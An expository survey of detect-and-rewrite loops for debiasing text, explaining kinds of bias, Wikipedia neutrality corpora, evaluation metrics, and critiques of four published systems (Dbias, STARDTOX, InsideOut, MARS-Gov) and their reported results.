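# Detect-and-rewrite loops for removing bias from text, and how to decide when a text is clean

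## What is a detect-and-rewrite loop, and what counts as bias in a text?

A detect-and-rewrite loop is a procedure for removing biased wording from a text. A program checks the text for bias, rewrites what it finds and checks the new version, repeating until the check finds nothing or the program reaches a set number of rounds. The text may come from a person or a language model. Researchers have built such systems for news articles, encyclopedia entries and government documents. In their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) class rewriting as post-processing, which changes finished text but not the model that produced it. They call an output "debiased" if it has been through a debiasing method, whether or not the method worked.

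The loop has three components. The *detector* classifies a text as biased or unbiased, often by scoring it. It can be a trained classifier or a prompted language model. The *extractor* marks the words or phrases that carry the bias. The *rewriter* replaces the marked words or rewrites the sentence around them.

```
round = 0
while detector(text) > threshold and round < cap:
    spans = extractor(text)
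    text  = rewriter(text, spans)
    round = round + 1
return text, detector(text)
```

The second line makes this a loop because it sends every rewritten text straight back to the detector. The threshold is the score above which the program treats a text as biased, and the cap is the largest number of rounds it may run. The program stops when the score is no longer above the threshold, or when it reaches the cap with the score still too high. Returning the final score with the text lets the user tell which happened.

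One model can fill several of these roles. *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit in which a single fine-tuned language model returns the verdict, the biased phrases, a replacement for each and a full rewrite in one answer. Dbias, an older pipeline for news articles, uses separate models. Some systems run the loop only once, which is a cap of 1 in the pseudocode above. *The "10th Juror"* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for Dutch government documents. If the system flags a sentence, a rewriter makes a minimal edit, and the same detection criteria are then applied to the result with rewriting switched off. The rewrite counts as a success only if it passes this second check.

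### Loaded wording, demeaning of groups, and slant

People who build these systems use "bias" to mean at least three things, and a loop that removes one of them may not remove the others.

**Loaded wording** is the most familiar kind of bias. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, contrast "Police dispersed the crowd after midnight" with "Police crushed a mob after midnight". Both sentences report the same event, and a reader can see the difference without any further context. Grammar can also introduce bias. Under one of their definitions, "Disability benefits were cut by 8%" is biased because it hides the minister who made the cut. But Fan, White and colleagues (2019), in *In Plain Sight*, had suggested turning active clauses into passive ones to reduce bias, so a rewriter that followed their advice could produce a sentence that is biased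 under the other definition.

**Stereotyping or demeaning of groups** covers slurs and contemptuous labels, negative generalisations about a group, and wording that treats one group as the norm. Wessel and colleagues suggest replacing "The neighborhood is being overrun by junkies" with "The neighborhood has seen an increase in people with opioid addiction". Gallegos and colleagues cite the phrase "both genders", which leaves out non-binary people. A reader can recognise wording like this from a single sentence, but often needs more of the text to recognise unequal treatment. "She responded emotionally and struggled to stay calm" might be a fair report, and it starts to look like a stereotype only beside a sentence that calls a man's similar response firm and strategic. Similarly, an article that quotes six male experts and includes women only as local residents may not contain any objectionable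 sentences.

**Slant through framing or omission** comes from what a text includes and leaves out. Suppose an article reports that city spending on "administration" rose 20% this year but doesn't mention that most of the rise came from reclassifying the budget category. Every word is neutral and the sentence is true, so an extractor has nothing to mark, and no rewriter could repair the sentence without information from outside the article.

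Fan and colleagues tried to measure how common the less visible sort is. For each of 100 news events, they collected one article from Fox News, one from the New York Times and one from the Huffington Post, and had annotators mark every biased passage. Of the 1,727 passages, 27.7% were lexical bias (how the article puts things) and 72.3% were what they call informational bias (tangential, speculative or background material that sways the reader). For example, when Fox News reported that Democratic presidential candidates had asked to see the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, it added that several of them "sought to gather new supporters and their email addresses". That detail would be harmless in an article about campaign methods. When annotators disagreed over whether a detail was relevant, they checked the other two articles and leaned towards relevant if another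 outlet had also used it. Van den Berg and Markert (2020), in *Context in Informational Bias Detection*, improved on a strong baseline by also giving their classifier other publishers' coverage of the event.

The boundary is not sharp, though. "The government finally caved and reduced the fee" is framing, but it is visible in the sentence itself. The classifier that Fan and colleagues trained on isolated sentences was somewhat better at finding sentences with informational bias than sentences with lexical bias, though it was poor at both. When it had to mark the exact words, which is the extractor's job, it did better on lexical bias. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) offers a finer scheme, with 38 types at the sentence level alone, and does not claim to be complete.

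### Wikipedia's policy as a working standard

Training or prompting a detector requires a definition of neutral text. Much of this research takes its definition from Wikipedia, whose neutral-point-of-view (NPOV) policy calls for representing all significant published views "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) divide the policy into tone and due weight. Tone means avoiding biased language, such as opinions stated as facts. Due weight means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. A simple classifier can check the tone of an excerpt, but checking due weight requires the whole article and its sources. Johnson, Liou and colleagues note that most quantitative research covers only tone.

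Wikipedia's neutrality standard also comes with a public record of people applying it, which most standards lack. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, collected 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 in which the editor had given neutrality as the reason. They discarded revisions that touched more than one sentence, changed more than half the words, or only fixed spelling or added references. The resulting Wiki Neutrality Corpus contains about 180,000 pairs of sentences, before and after correction, and some 385,000 neighbouring sentences that the editors left alone, which serve as neutral examples.

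Their opening example is a headline, "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician", in which their model changes "exposed" to "described". "Exposed" presupposes that what follows is true, whereas "described" means only that somebody said it. The model keeps "unprincipled", which fits the policy because it prohibits stating opinions as facts, not reporting opinions. But a detector that flags harsh adjectives could easily flag the corrected headline again.

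Most of the bias in the corpus is loaded wording. In a hand-labelled sample of 500 pairs, 57.7% involved subjective words ("pilfered from" instead of "based on"), 25.0% involved words like "exposed" that raise or lower the credibility of a claim, and 11.7% involved assumptions about gender, race or another demographic category. The remaining 5.6% was noise. Since each pair covers only one sentence, a model can learn very little about omission from the corpus.

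The model itself is now history, but its two-part design is easy to recognise in later systems. The detecting part gives each word $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being biased. It computes this from a vector that represents the word in its context (from BERT, a language model of 2018) and from linguistic features, such as whether the word is on a list of hedges. For training, a word counted as biased if the editor had changed or deleted it. The editing part, built like a translation model, holds its own vector $h_i$ for each word and adjusts it:

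$$h_i' = h_i + p_i \cdot v$$

Here $v$ is a learned vector that marks a word for change, and words the detector scores as more likely to be biased get more of it. On 1,000 test sentences in which the editor had changed a single word, the detector ranked that word highest 75.9% of the time, compared with 54.3% for crowdworkers. The rewritten sentence matched the editor's exactly 45.8% of the time. The model rewrote each sentence once and did not run the detector on the result.

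More recent work often skips training and puts the policy in a prompt. *WETBench* (2025), a benchmark for spotting machine-written text on Wikipedia, uses a prompt that includes the policy's main principles and a request for as few changes as possible. The prompt in *Beyond Similarity* (2026) contains excerpts from the policy and an instruction to apply only guidance that the model can carry out with information already in the sentence, and otherwise to copy the sentence unchanged. This is a sensible guard against invented facts, but it also prevents the model from applying most of the guidance on due weight.

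How good is the standard? Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser (2023), in *It's All Relative*, read 100 randomly chosen neutrality edits and agreed that 82 had reduced bias. The other 18 seemed harmless to them but not clearly an improvement. So some of the "biased" sentences in such data are probably fine, and an unedited "neutral" sentence is one that an editor did not touch, which is weaker than one that an editor approved. (Disagreement over what is neutral goes deeper than noisy labels, as a later section shows.)

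### Terms of measurement

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | The detector score above which a text counts as biased | At a threshold of 0.5, a sentence scoring 0.62 goes to the rewriter and one scoring 0.48 passes |
| False positive | Neutral text that the detector flags | It flags "Police dispersed the crowd after midnight" |
| False negative | Biased text that the detector passes | It passes "Police crushed a mob after midnight" |
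| Precision | The share of flagged texts that are biased | The detector flags 10 sentences and 7 are biased: 0.7 |
| Recall | The share of biased texts that the detector flags | The same 7 come from a batch with 20 biased sentences: 0.35 |
| Edit distance | The number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, usually divided by length | "Exposed" to "described" is one substitution in a seven-word headline: 1/7, or 0.14 |
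| Semantic similarity | Closeness of meaning, estimated by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts) | "The city lowered the fee" and "The city reduced the fee" should score close to 1 |
| LLM judge | A language model with a prompt to score or compare texts | A model reads a rewrite and gives it 4 out of 5 for neutrality |

A false positive from the detector sends a neutral sentence to the rewriter, while a false negative ends the loop with the bias still in place. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

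Dadu, Pant and Mamidi (2020), in *Towards Detection of Subjective Bias using Contextualized Word Embeddings*, trained sentence detectors on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. Their best combination of models reached a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.677 on data with about as many neutral sentences as biased ones. Given 100 of each, the detector would flag about 68 biased sentences and 25 neutral ones, and would miss 32 biased ones. Precision also depends on how common biased sentences are. If only one sentence in ten were biased, the same detector's precision would fall to about 0.23, meaning most of the sentences it flagged would be neutral. Newer systems can do much better on the kind of text they were built for. Miao and colleagues report that theirs flags 2.5% of neutral Dutch government sentences.

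A bias threshold set for one kind of text does not work well for another. Suresh and colleagues point out that a Wikipedia article that counts as biased can still be more objective than a fairly neutral political speech. They prefer to ask which of two texts is more biased, which requires no threshold.

Semantic similarity is usually computed as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, $\cos(u, w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$, which is 1 when they point the same way. Miao and colleagues use it to compare each original sentence with its rewrite.

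LLM judges are convenient but do not always agree with each other. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), four models scored text from the two encyclopedias against a written definition of neutrality. All four gave the same score 34% of the time on Wikipedia's text and 14% of the time on Grokipedia's text. On Wikipedia's text, their scores were within one point of each other 91% of the time.

### Why one rewrite may not be enough

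A biased sentence often has more than one thing wrong with it. In the full Wiki Neutrality Corpus, editors changed about four words per sentence on average, and extractors do not find everything. Radwan and colleagues tested two versions of their toolkit on 350 news samples, half of them biased. The smaller model found 85% of the biased words and the larger one 71%. (The larger model was the more cautious of the two, and better at leaving unbiased text alone.)

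A single pass can miss a loaded word. Pryzant and colleagues ran their model on the headline "Paul Ryan desperately searches for a new focus amid Russia scandal". When they directed the model to "desperately", it deleted that word and kept "scandal". When they directed it to "scandal", it did the reverse. A second pass gives the detector a chance to catch the remaining word. Short loaded phrases are easy to overlook in otherwise plain sentences. *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation* (2021) describes models that wrote one neutral article from politically opposed reports of the same event. The models removed much of the informational bias, since a detail that only one side reports is suspect, but the share of output with only lexical bias barely changed.

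The rewriter can also introduce problems. The two-part model of 2019 rewrote "Activists have filed a lawsuit" as "Critics of it have filed a lawsuit", which replaces one label with another and implies that these people oppose something. Modern language models write far better sentences but can also introduce problems. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how they rewrite arguments, cites earlier findings that their prose tends to be more positive than people's, and raises the possibility that a rewrite could turn an argument against something into an argument for it. Radwan and colleagues measured fabricated content at 3.6% for their larger model and 5.3% for the smaller. In pilot runs, Miao and colleagues found that broad rewrites often improved the tone but changed who did what, so they told their rewriter to preserve names, dates, obligations and eligibility rules. Running the detector again can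 catch a new loaded word, but it cannot be relied on to catch a changed fact in neutral wording, because the detector scores only bias.

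## How do existing loops find and rewrite biased wording?

Published systems differ mainly in what information the detector gives the rewriter and in the standard a rewrite must meet to be accepted. A pipeline from 2022 masks loaded words and has a small model fill the gaps. Later systems give a language model a score, a critique or a summary of the relevant law, and ask it to rewrite the text. Only two of the four systems below have a documented way to rewrite a text again when the new version fails the check.

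### Masking loaded words and refilling the gaps

*Dbias* (Raza, Reji and Ding, 2022) describes a pipeline for news articles built from three small language models that predate today's chatbots. Each model has a single job, which makes it easy to follow a sentence through the system. The paper's running example is a New York Post headline from December 2021, "Don't buy the pseudo-scientific hype about tornadoes and climate change".

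1. The detector classifies the headline as biased.
2. The extractor marks "pseudo-scientific hype".
3. The program masks the marked phrase, leaving "Don't buy the ____ about tornadoes and climate change".
4. A third model suggests words for the gap, which gives a list of candidate headlines.
5. The candidates go back to the detector, and one that passes becomes the output: "Don't buy the information about tornadoes and climate change".

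(For this headline the paper gives only the marked phrase and the final version. Steps 3 to 5 follow its general procedure.)

The detector is DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters. Raza and colleagues trained it on MBIC, a dataset of about 17,000 news sentences. Crowdworkers had labelled the sentences as biased or unbiased and picked out the biased words, and the team added more by hand. The detector found 74% of the biased sentences, and 76% of the sentences it flagged were biased. It performed slightly better than the larger models they tried.

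The extractor is a named-entity recognition tool built on RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training procedure. Such tools normally tag the names of people and places, but this one tags biased phrases. It found 65% of them, with a precision of 0.66. The pipeline rewrites a biased word only if the detector flags the sentence and the extractor marks the word. If the two models' errors were independent, the pipeline would catch only about 48% of biased words (0.74 × 0.65).

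BERT was originally trained to predict words hidden at random, but here the program hides only the words that the extractor marked, and BERT fills the gaps. If the extractor marks several expressions, the program hides and replaces one at a time, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. For a headline about the singer Billie Eilish apologising for "mouthing an anti-Asian derogatory term", it makes one copy with a gap in place of "mouthing" and another with a gap in place of "derogatory term". Each copy still contains one of the marked expressions, which could make BERT more likely to suggest similar language.

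BERT also predicts whichever words are likely in the context, whether or not they are neutral, and in a slanted sentence the likeliest word may be slanted. Raza and colleagues say they assume the new words are neutral, and they consider this assumption validated by their experiments. Within the pipeline, only the second run of the detector favours neutral candidates over loaded ones.

The tornado headline shows how this can go wrong. The rewrite turns advice to distrust exaggerated claims about tornadoes and climate change into advice to distrust information about those topics, which is more sweeping and arguably more slanted. "Don't buy" remains because the extractor never marked it. Raza and colleagues present the result as an example of a non-biased sentence. They write that replacing words did not affect the content or overall opinion of the news in their analysis, though they think more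 testing may be necessary.

### An acceptance rule that any improvement satisfies

The program generates perhaps five or ten candidates and sends them to the detector. It accepts a candidate with bias probability $p_{\text{new}}$ if

$$p_{\text{new}} < 0.5 \quad \text{or} \quad p_{\text{new}} < p_{\text{previous}}$$

where $p_{\text{previous}}$ is the probability for what the paper calls "the previous de-biased sentence". Presumably this means the original when there is no earlier rewrite.

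Suppose the detector gives the previous version 0.95 and a candidate 0.94. The rule accepts the candidate because its score is lower, even though it is still far above the 0.5 threshold. Whenever the previous version scores 0.5 or more, the threshold makes no difference, because any candidate that scores under 0.5 also scores lower than the previous version and would be accepted anyway.

That test is easy to pass with several candidates. If each new word were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the others, at least one of five would lower it 97% of the time, and at least one of ten would do so 99.9% of the time. Changing "or" to "and" would make the threshold matter, but the program would then sometimes have nothing to return.

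The rule fits the paper's modest aim of producing words that are unbiased "or at least less biased". But the package's page, Reji and Raza, *Detecting Bias and ensuring Fairness in AI solutions*, describes the output as text "that is free from bias", which the rule cannot guarantee even by the detector's standard. The code repository, Reji, Raza and Ding (2022), *Fairness in AI*, lists the output more cautiously as recommendations with their bias probability, so a user can at least see when an accepted sentence still scores 0.94.

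As documented, Dbias writes several versions of a sentence, scores them and stops. The paper's phrase "previous de-biased sentence" suggests a series of attempts, but the paper describes only one return to the detector. It does not describe a second round of marking and masking, or what happens if every candidate fails. A shorter workshop paper, Raza, Reji and colleagues (2022), *An Approach to Ensure Fairness in News Articles*, gives the same rule with up to 15 or so candidates and no further rounds. The package documentation describes one function call that takes a sentence and returns recommendations.

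### What a fall in the detector's recall can mean

Raza and colleagues also tested their detector on the data before and after rewriting, and its recall fell from 0.784 to 0.704. They had expected lower scores after rewriting because a detector should miss biased terms that are no longer there.

How good this result is depends on which sentences counted as biased in the second test. If every sentence kept its original label, the detector flagged 784 of every 1,000 originally biased sentences before rewriting and 704 afterwards. Rewriting then got a net 80 past the detector, about a tenth of those it had flagged, which would be a weak result for a pipeline that uses this same kind of detector when choosing its rewrites. If somebody relabelled the sentences after rewriting, lower recall would mean that the detector missed a larger share of the remaining bias, which would be a reason to trust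 the detector less.

The paper's explanation fits better if the rewritten sentences kept their original labels, and it mentions no relabelling. But the precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that about 45% of the test sentences counted as biased before rewriting and 42% afterwards, so the labels or the test set seem to have changed. The paper also cites an increase in precision after rewriting as evidence of fewer false positives, but its table shows precision falling from 0.735 to 0.690. Whichever labels were used, the fall in recall shows only how the detector responded to the new sentences, because no readers were asked whether they were less biased.

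Their main fairness result, a ratio called disparate impact, needs similar care. Here it compares how often the "biased" label goes with disadvantaged groups and with advantaged ones. The ratio moved from 0.702 to 1.012, where 1 means equal rates, but two groups can have equal rates while both attract a lot of biased wording.

### Sending back a critique instead of marked words

Later toolkits kept the three roles but used larger models. *UnBIAS* combines a classifier, a tagger for biased terms and a rewriter, and its models build on BERT, RoBERTa and Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. UnBias-Plus, a toolkit by Radwan and colleagues, uses one model for all three roles.

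The system in *STARDTOX* (Tahmasebi, Nikzad and colleagues) has no extractor. The paper is undated, and its experiments use GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models. The design is still instructive because it checks for bias and quality separately, and because the paper gives results for each round.

GPT-3.5 answers a prompt. A bias evaluator and a "performance" evaluator, which checks quality, then score the answer independently, with no record of earlier rounds. A rule-based coordinator compares the scores with thresholds, which in the paper's example are toxicity below 0.1 and fluency above 0.8. If the answer meets all the thresholds, the coordinator returns it. If not, the coordinator adds the feedback to a new prompt and GPT-3.5 tries again, up to a maximum number of rounds. The feedback can show that the answer was too toxic or not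 fluent enough, but no component marks the words responsible or limits what GPT-3.5 can change.

Tahmasebi and colleagues first tried this on half-finished sentences from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts. They chose 100 openings with moderate toxicity scores and 100 with high ones, and had the model write 25 completions for each. The Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity, provided both the feedback inside the loop and the final toxicity scores. A language model scored coherence, fluency and relevance. These are the results for the highly toxic openings, as percentages:

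| Version | Toxicity | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 without the loop | 16.37 | 97.14 | 91.32 | 96.68 |
| With quality evaluator, round 1 | 11.09 | 89.29 | 90.83 | 93.57 |
| With quality evaluator, round 2 | 10.29 | 88.39 | 90.31 | 93.22 |
| Without quality evaluator, round 1 | 10.16 | 89.64 | 90.81 | 94.27 |
| Without quality evaluator, round 2 | 8.68 | 89.44 | 90.38 | 94.00 |

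Most of the improvement came in the first round. The same was true of the moderately toxic openings, where toxicity with the quality evaluator fell from 12.09 to 5.50 and then to 5.10. Fewer texts needed a second revision (12% to 35%, depending on the dataset) than a first (25% to 46%).

Tahmasebi and colleagues' results do not show that the quality evaluator preserved quality, although they write that dropping it lowers toxicity slightly at a minor cost to fluency and coherence, and that this confirms the value of quality feedback. After two rounds on the highly toxic openings, the version without the evaluator did better on all four measures. On the moderately toxic openings, it had lower toxicity (4.85 against 5.10), higher relevance (96.88 against 95.18), almost identical coherence (90.76 against 90.70) and slightly lower fluency (by 0.24 points). With 100 openings in each set, many of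 these differences may be noise.

A possible explanation is that few answers scored low enough for the evaluator to reject. If the fluency threshold was 0.8, as in the paper's example, an average answer, at about 0.9, would pass easily. But coherence on the highly toxic openings fell by almost nine points compared with plain GPT-3.5, and no threshold seems to have prevented this.

Three of the four versions of Self-Debias, an older method that changes how a model picks its words, produced less toxic text than the full system on the highly toxic openings, scoring 9.29 to 9.80 compared with 10.29. But their text was much less coherent, at 74% to 79%.

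### How a bias score can improve while the answers get worse

The second experiment used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Each question has a short context and three possible answers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". "Unknown" is correct for ambiguous questions, where the context doesn't give the answer, but not for disambiguated ones, where it does. Tahmasebi and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each of 11 categories. The bias score measures how much the model favours stereotyped answers, so lower is better.

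| Version | Ambiguous: bias score | Ambiguous: accuracy | Disambiguated: bias score | Disambiguated: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 without the loop | 58.07 | 32.70 | 9.47 | 83.97 |
| One prompt asking for fairness | 30.39 | 26.41 | 7.57 | 72.00 |
| Loop, round 1 | 20.96 | 28.23 | 7.62 | 71.15 |
| Loop, round 2 | 16.14 | 17.61 | 1.14 | 71.75 |

On ambiguous questions, the bias score fell in each round, from 58.07 to 20.96 to 16.14, but accuracy also fell, from 32.70% to 28.23% to 17.61%. The correct answer to these questions is "unknown", so the model chose a person without any basis in about 67% of cases before the loop and about 82% after the last round. The bias score still improved because more of these unfounded answers went against the stereotype. A model that picked a person at random would show no preference for stereotypes but would get every ambiguous question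 wrong.

The coordinator returns an answer once it passes, so only rejected answers can change. Accuracy fell by 10.6 points in the second round, so the bias evaluator must have rejected correct answers to at least 10.6% of the questions. That is more than a third of the answers that were correct after the first round. The evaluator was a language model prompted to score how well the context supported the chosen answer. It may have given "unknown" a low score because the context offers no positive support for it, but the published results cannot confirm this.

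Tahmasebi and colleagues left out the quality evaluator for BBQ on the grounds that fairness and correctness generally go together in these questions, and they say the loop reduced bias "without sacrificing accuracy". The results on the ambiguous questions contradict both claims. Even on the disambiguated questions, accuracy fell by about 12 points, although a single prompt asking for fairness lowered it by almost exactly as much. On the ambiguous questions, a question-answering version of Self-Debias, which has the model reconsider its answer, reached a bias score of 18.02, nearly as low as the loop's, with an accuracy of 36.72%, twice the loop's.

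### Letting the model decide when to stop

STARDTOX ends when scores meet thresholds. Another design has a language model review the text and signal when to stop. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) uses this design for a kind of bias that would be hard for an extractor to mark. In the study, models wrote scripts in which a journalist interviews people from ten countries about their culture. The models usually wrote the journalist as an insider when the interviewee was American and often as an outsider when the interviewee came from elsewhere.

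The version that can repeat is a "planning agent". In each round, GPT-4o reviews the current script against fairness guidelines it had generated and chooses "rewrite" or "end". If it chooses "rewrite", it also produces a critique, a plan of changes and a complete new script, which goes into the next round. The process ends when GPT-4o chooses "end" or after three rounds. Wan and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but it left out so many of the required critiques and reasons that they report results only for GPT-4o.

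One reported run produced an interview with Henry, a 50-year-old American writer. The first draft went straight to Thanksgiving and assumed that everyone knew about it. In round 1, the review criticised this assumption, the lack of local variation and the journalist's familiarity with the material. The rewrite stated a purpose for readers who might not know the holiday. In round 2, GPT-4o found the script better but still too familiar, and added questions about how Henry would explain Thanksgiving to someone who had never heard of it. In round 3, it chose to end the loop. Each critique identified specific problems to fix in the next rewrite, which a toxicity score cannot do.

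Wan and colleagues measured the results by using a different model, o4-mini, to judge whether the journalist in each script sounded like an outsider. Its agreement with two human annotators was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the annotators did not agree much better with each other. The test covered about 50 scripts per country.

Before any rewriting, none of the American scripts had an outsider's perspective, compared with an average of 61% for the other nine countries. After the planning agent's work, the figures were 80% and 93%. The paper reports that the gap fell from 56.3 points to 12.5, a 78% reduction, though its figures for individual countries imply a starting gap of 60.6. The gap narrowed because most of the American scripts took on an outsider's perspective, and scripts about the other countries did so more often too. This is a success if the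 aim is to treat every culture alike, but it also means that more scripts present countries such as Zambia or Pakistan as foreign places.

The extra rounds also show little sign of narrowing the gap. A simpler version, in which GPT-4o reflected on its draft once and rewrote it once, left a gap of 12.7 points. With about 50 scripts per country, a single American script moves the gap by about two points, so the two gaps are effectively the same. The planning agent did produce more even results across the ten countries, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, compared with 8.7 for the single reflection.

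### One careful rewrite, with the option of giving up

MARS-Gov, the 2026 system for Dutch government documents, focuses mainly on deciding whether to rewrite. Miao and colleagues point out that a phrase can be harmless when it describes a procedure but discriminatory when it presents a group as risky or incompetent. Their detector therefore works in several steps, most of which call the same language model with different prompts.

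1. The program searches a library of Dutch equal-treatment law, anti-discrimination policy and guides to inclusive language. It searches by keyword and by meaning, and then adds neighbouring passages. The model summarises the relevant points without giving a verdict.
2. A "scout" prompt lists the social groups that the sentence mentions or implies.
3. Nine "juror" prompts each consider one area: disability, migration, colonialism, religion, gender, LGBTQ+ people, culture, education and class, or welfare. Each juror reports a verdict, a confidence level, a severity and a short reason. If the scout finds a group that none of them covers, the program creates a temporary juror for it, which is the "10th juror" of the title.
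4. Fixed rules decide what happens next. A confident finding by the scout, or weaker findings by several jurors, sends the sentence to the "judge". So does a missing or garbled report. If there is no alert, the program clears the sentence.
5. The judge prompt gives the final verdict from the sentence, the legal summary and the jurors' reports. It does not include the outcome of step 4.
6. If the verdict is "biased", the rewriter makes its minimal edit, and the program re-checks the new sentence by the same criteria.

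The judge uses a written definition that counts a sentence as biased if it contains a prohibited term, unless it is quoting or criticising harmful language. A sentence is also biased if it shows stereotyping, exclusion, unequal power or prejudice against a specific group that it names or clearly implies. This definition is narrower than the one behind Dbias. The tornado headline would probably pass because "pseudo-scientific hype" isn't aimed at a social group.

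The rewriter's instructions forbid new facts, numbers, people or causal claims. If it can find no safe rewrite, it returns an empty string, which Miao and colleagues count as a failure to remove the bias. None of the other three designs has a documented option like this. The option matters because some sentences are biased in what they propose as well as in their wording, and a rewriter that must always return text has to change the proposal or leave the bias in.

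One of Miao and colleagues' worked examples comes close to this problem. The original sentence argues that the municipality should combat benefit fraud with stricter home visits to single mothers with a migration background in the Schilderswijk, a neighbourhood in The Hague, because this group has historically lacked administrative insight. The jurors for migration, gender, class and welfare all flag it. The rewrite keeps the goal of fighting fraud but uses objective risk indicators instead of targeting the group. If the sentence came from a real policy, the new version would describe a different and fairer policy. It should still pass the re-check, because the new sentence is free of bias. Miao and colleagues warn that people could use such a tool to sanitise the wording of a discriminatory policy without changing the policy. They want experts to review every suggestion and the original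 text to stay on record.

A failed re-check does not send the sentence back to the rewriter. The program records the verdict and stops, so each sentence gets at most one rewrite. (Miao and colleagues also measure how often the rewrites pass, which belongs with the methods of testing discussed later.)

### How much the elaborate detector improves detection

Miao and colleagues tested detection on a dataset of 3,747 Dutch government sentences labeled by experts. The figures below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for BERTje, a small Dutch version of BERT that they trained on the dataset. F1 combines precision and recall in one number.

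| Detector | F1 | Neutral sentences flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 0.664 | 15.2% |
| Prompt with 12 worked examples | 0.743 | 9.6% |
| One prompt with the legal evidence and all the tasks | 0.812 | 6.7% |
| BERTje | 0.812 | 3.1% |
| MARS-Gov | 0.880 | 2.5% |

The published rates imply that about 15% of the test sentences were biased, or 152 in a batch of 1,000. The plain prompt would flag about 138 of these, along with 129 neutral sentences. MARS-Gov, a more elaborate procedure, would flag 136 biased sentences and 21 neutral ones. It therefore finds no more bias than the plain prompt, but it flags over 100 fewer neutral sentences, which is valuable when every flag triggers a rewrite.

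Over two thirds of the improvement in F1 came from a better prompt and the legal evidence, both of which can be handled in a single call. Splitting the work between jurors and a judge added the remaining 0.068. The legal library may have helped more on this dataset than it would on others, because it includes notes on the dataset's bias categories.

BERTje's F1 fell from 0.812 to 0.554 when the researchers replaced some of the biased terms with alternatives and kept the labels, while that of MARS-Gov fell only to 0.853. A detector that has learned particular words may be especially unreliable in a loop, since the rewriter is meant to replace those words.

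In another test, they removed one juror at a time, together with its list of warning terms, and tried the system on the kind of bias that juror had covered. The average F1 was 0.807 with only the remaining jurors and 0.875 when the scout added temporary ones. The scout's first description matched the missing category 85% of the time. Covering the missing category also matters for rewriting, because a juror for a neighbouring category may detect that a sentence is negative without identifying who it harms, and the rewriter needs that information to make a small edit.

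All this makes the detector slow and expensive. MARS-Gov averages about 12 model calls and 19 seconds per sentence, and costs $7.35 per 1,000 sentences, compared with $0.85 for the plain prompt. The rules in step 4 clear about 65% of sentences early. Without them, the cost would rise to $18.30 with no change in accuracy. Rewriting and re-checking each sentence several times would add to these costs in every round.

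### The designs compared

| System | Detector | Extractor | Rewriter | What is fed back | What ends the process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dbias | DistilBERT | RoBERTa tags biased phrases | BERT fills the masked gaps | Candidate sentences go to the detector once | A candidate scores under 0.5, or lower than the previous version |
| STARDTOX | Perspective API for completions, a language model for BBQ | None | GPT-3.5 writes a new answer | Scores and critiques go to GPT-3.5 in a new prompt | The answer meets every threshold, or reaches the cap |
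| InsideOut's planning agent | GPT-4o reviews the script against guidelines | None, though the critique describes the problems | GPT-4o, in the same reply as the review | The new script goes into the next review | GPT-4o chooses "end", or three rounds pass |
| MARS-Gov | Legal search, scout, jurors, fixed rules and judge | Jurors cite the wording that concerns them | A language model makes the smallest edit it can | The new sentence goes to the detector once | The program clears the sentence, the rewriter returns nothing, or the re-check finishes with either verdict |

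An extractor limits the rewriter to the words it marks. Dbias cannot repair "Don't buy" because the extractor didn't mark it, but it also cannot rewrite the rest of the headline. GPT-3.5 in STARDTOX has no such limit, so it may fix a problem that no earlier step located, or it may lose the sentence's meaning. MARS-Gov falls between the two. Its rewriter is given the wording that the jurors cited and can edit the whole sentence, and only its instructions keep the edit small.

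The papers on STARDTOX and InsideOut's planning agent, the two systems that repeat, don't report how many texts reached the cap without passing. Their averages therefore mix texts that passed the check with texts that never did.

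## What does a detector's "unbiased" verdict show?

All of these systems use a detector, or a model acting as one, to decide whether a rewrite is acceptable. Any detector will pass some biased text on a single check. A loop also gives the rewriter several chances to pass, because it tries again after each failure and stops at the first success.

### Error rates on news sentences

Most published tests of news bias detectors use BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts), a set of sentences on controversial topics from US news articles of 2017 to 2020. Spinde, Plank and colleagues introduced it in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022). Trained annotators marked any biased words in each sentence and labelled the sentence as biased or not. The original set has 3,700 sentences. A later release has 4,121, including a test set of 1,000.

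In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026) fine-tuned four small language models on BABE. The models' macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 for biased sentences and the F1 for neutral ones) ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, and the paper lists earlier systems at 0.80 to 0.93. Fahs and colleagues also had four models with no training on bias judge whether a sentence implied the statement "This example is biased", and three of them did no better than chance.

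Differences of a few points between such scores mean little, because the same detector's score can vary by more than that from test to test. *To Bias or Not to Bias* (2025) introduced bias-detector, a version of RoBERTa, and reported a macro-F1 of 0.93, averaged over five splits of the data. One of the detector's developers later tested it again and got 0.85. *HierBias* (2026), which presents a competing detector, reports an F1 of 0.83 for bias-detector.

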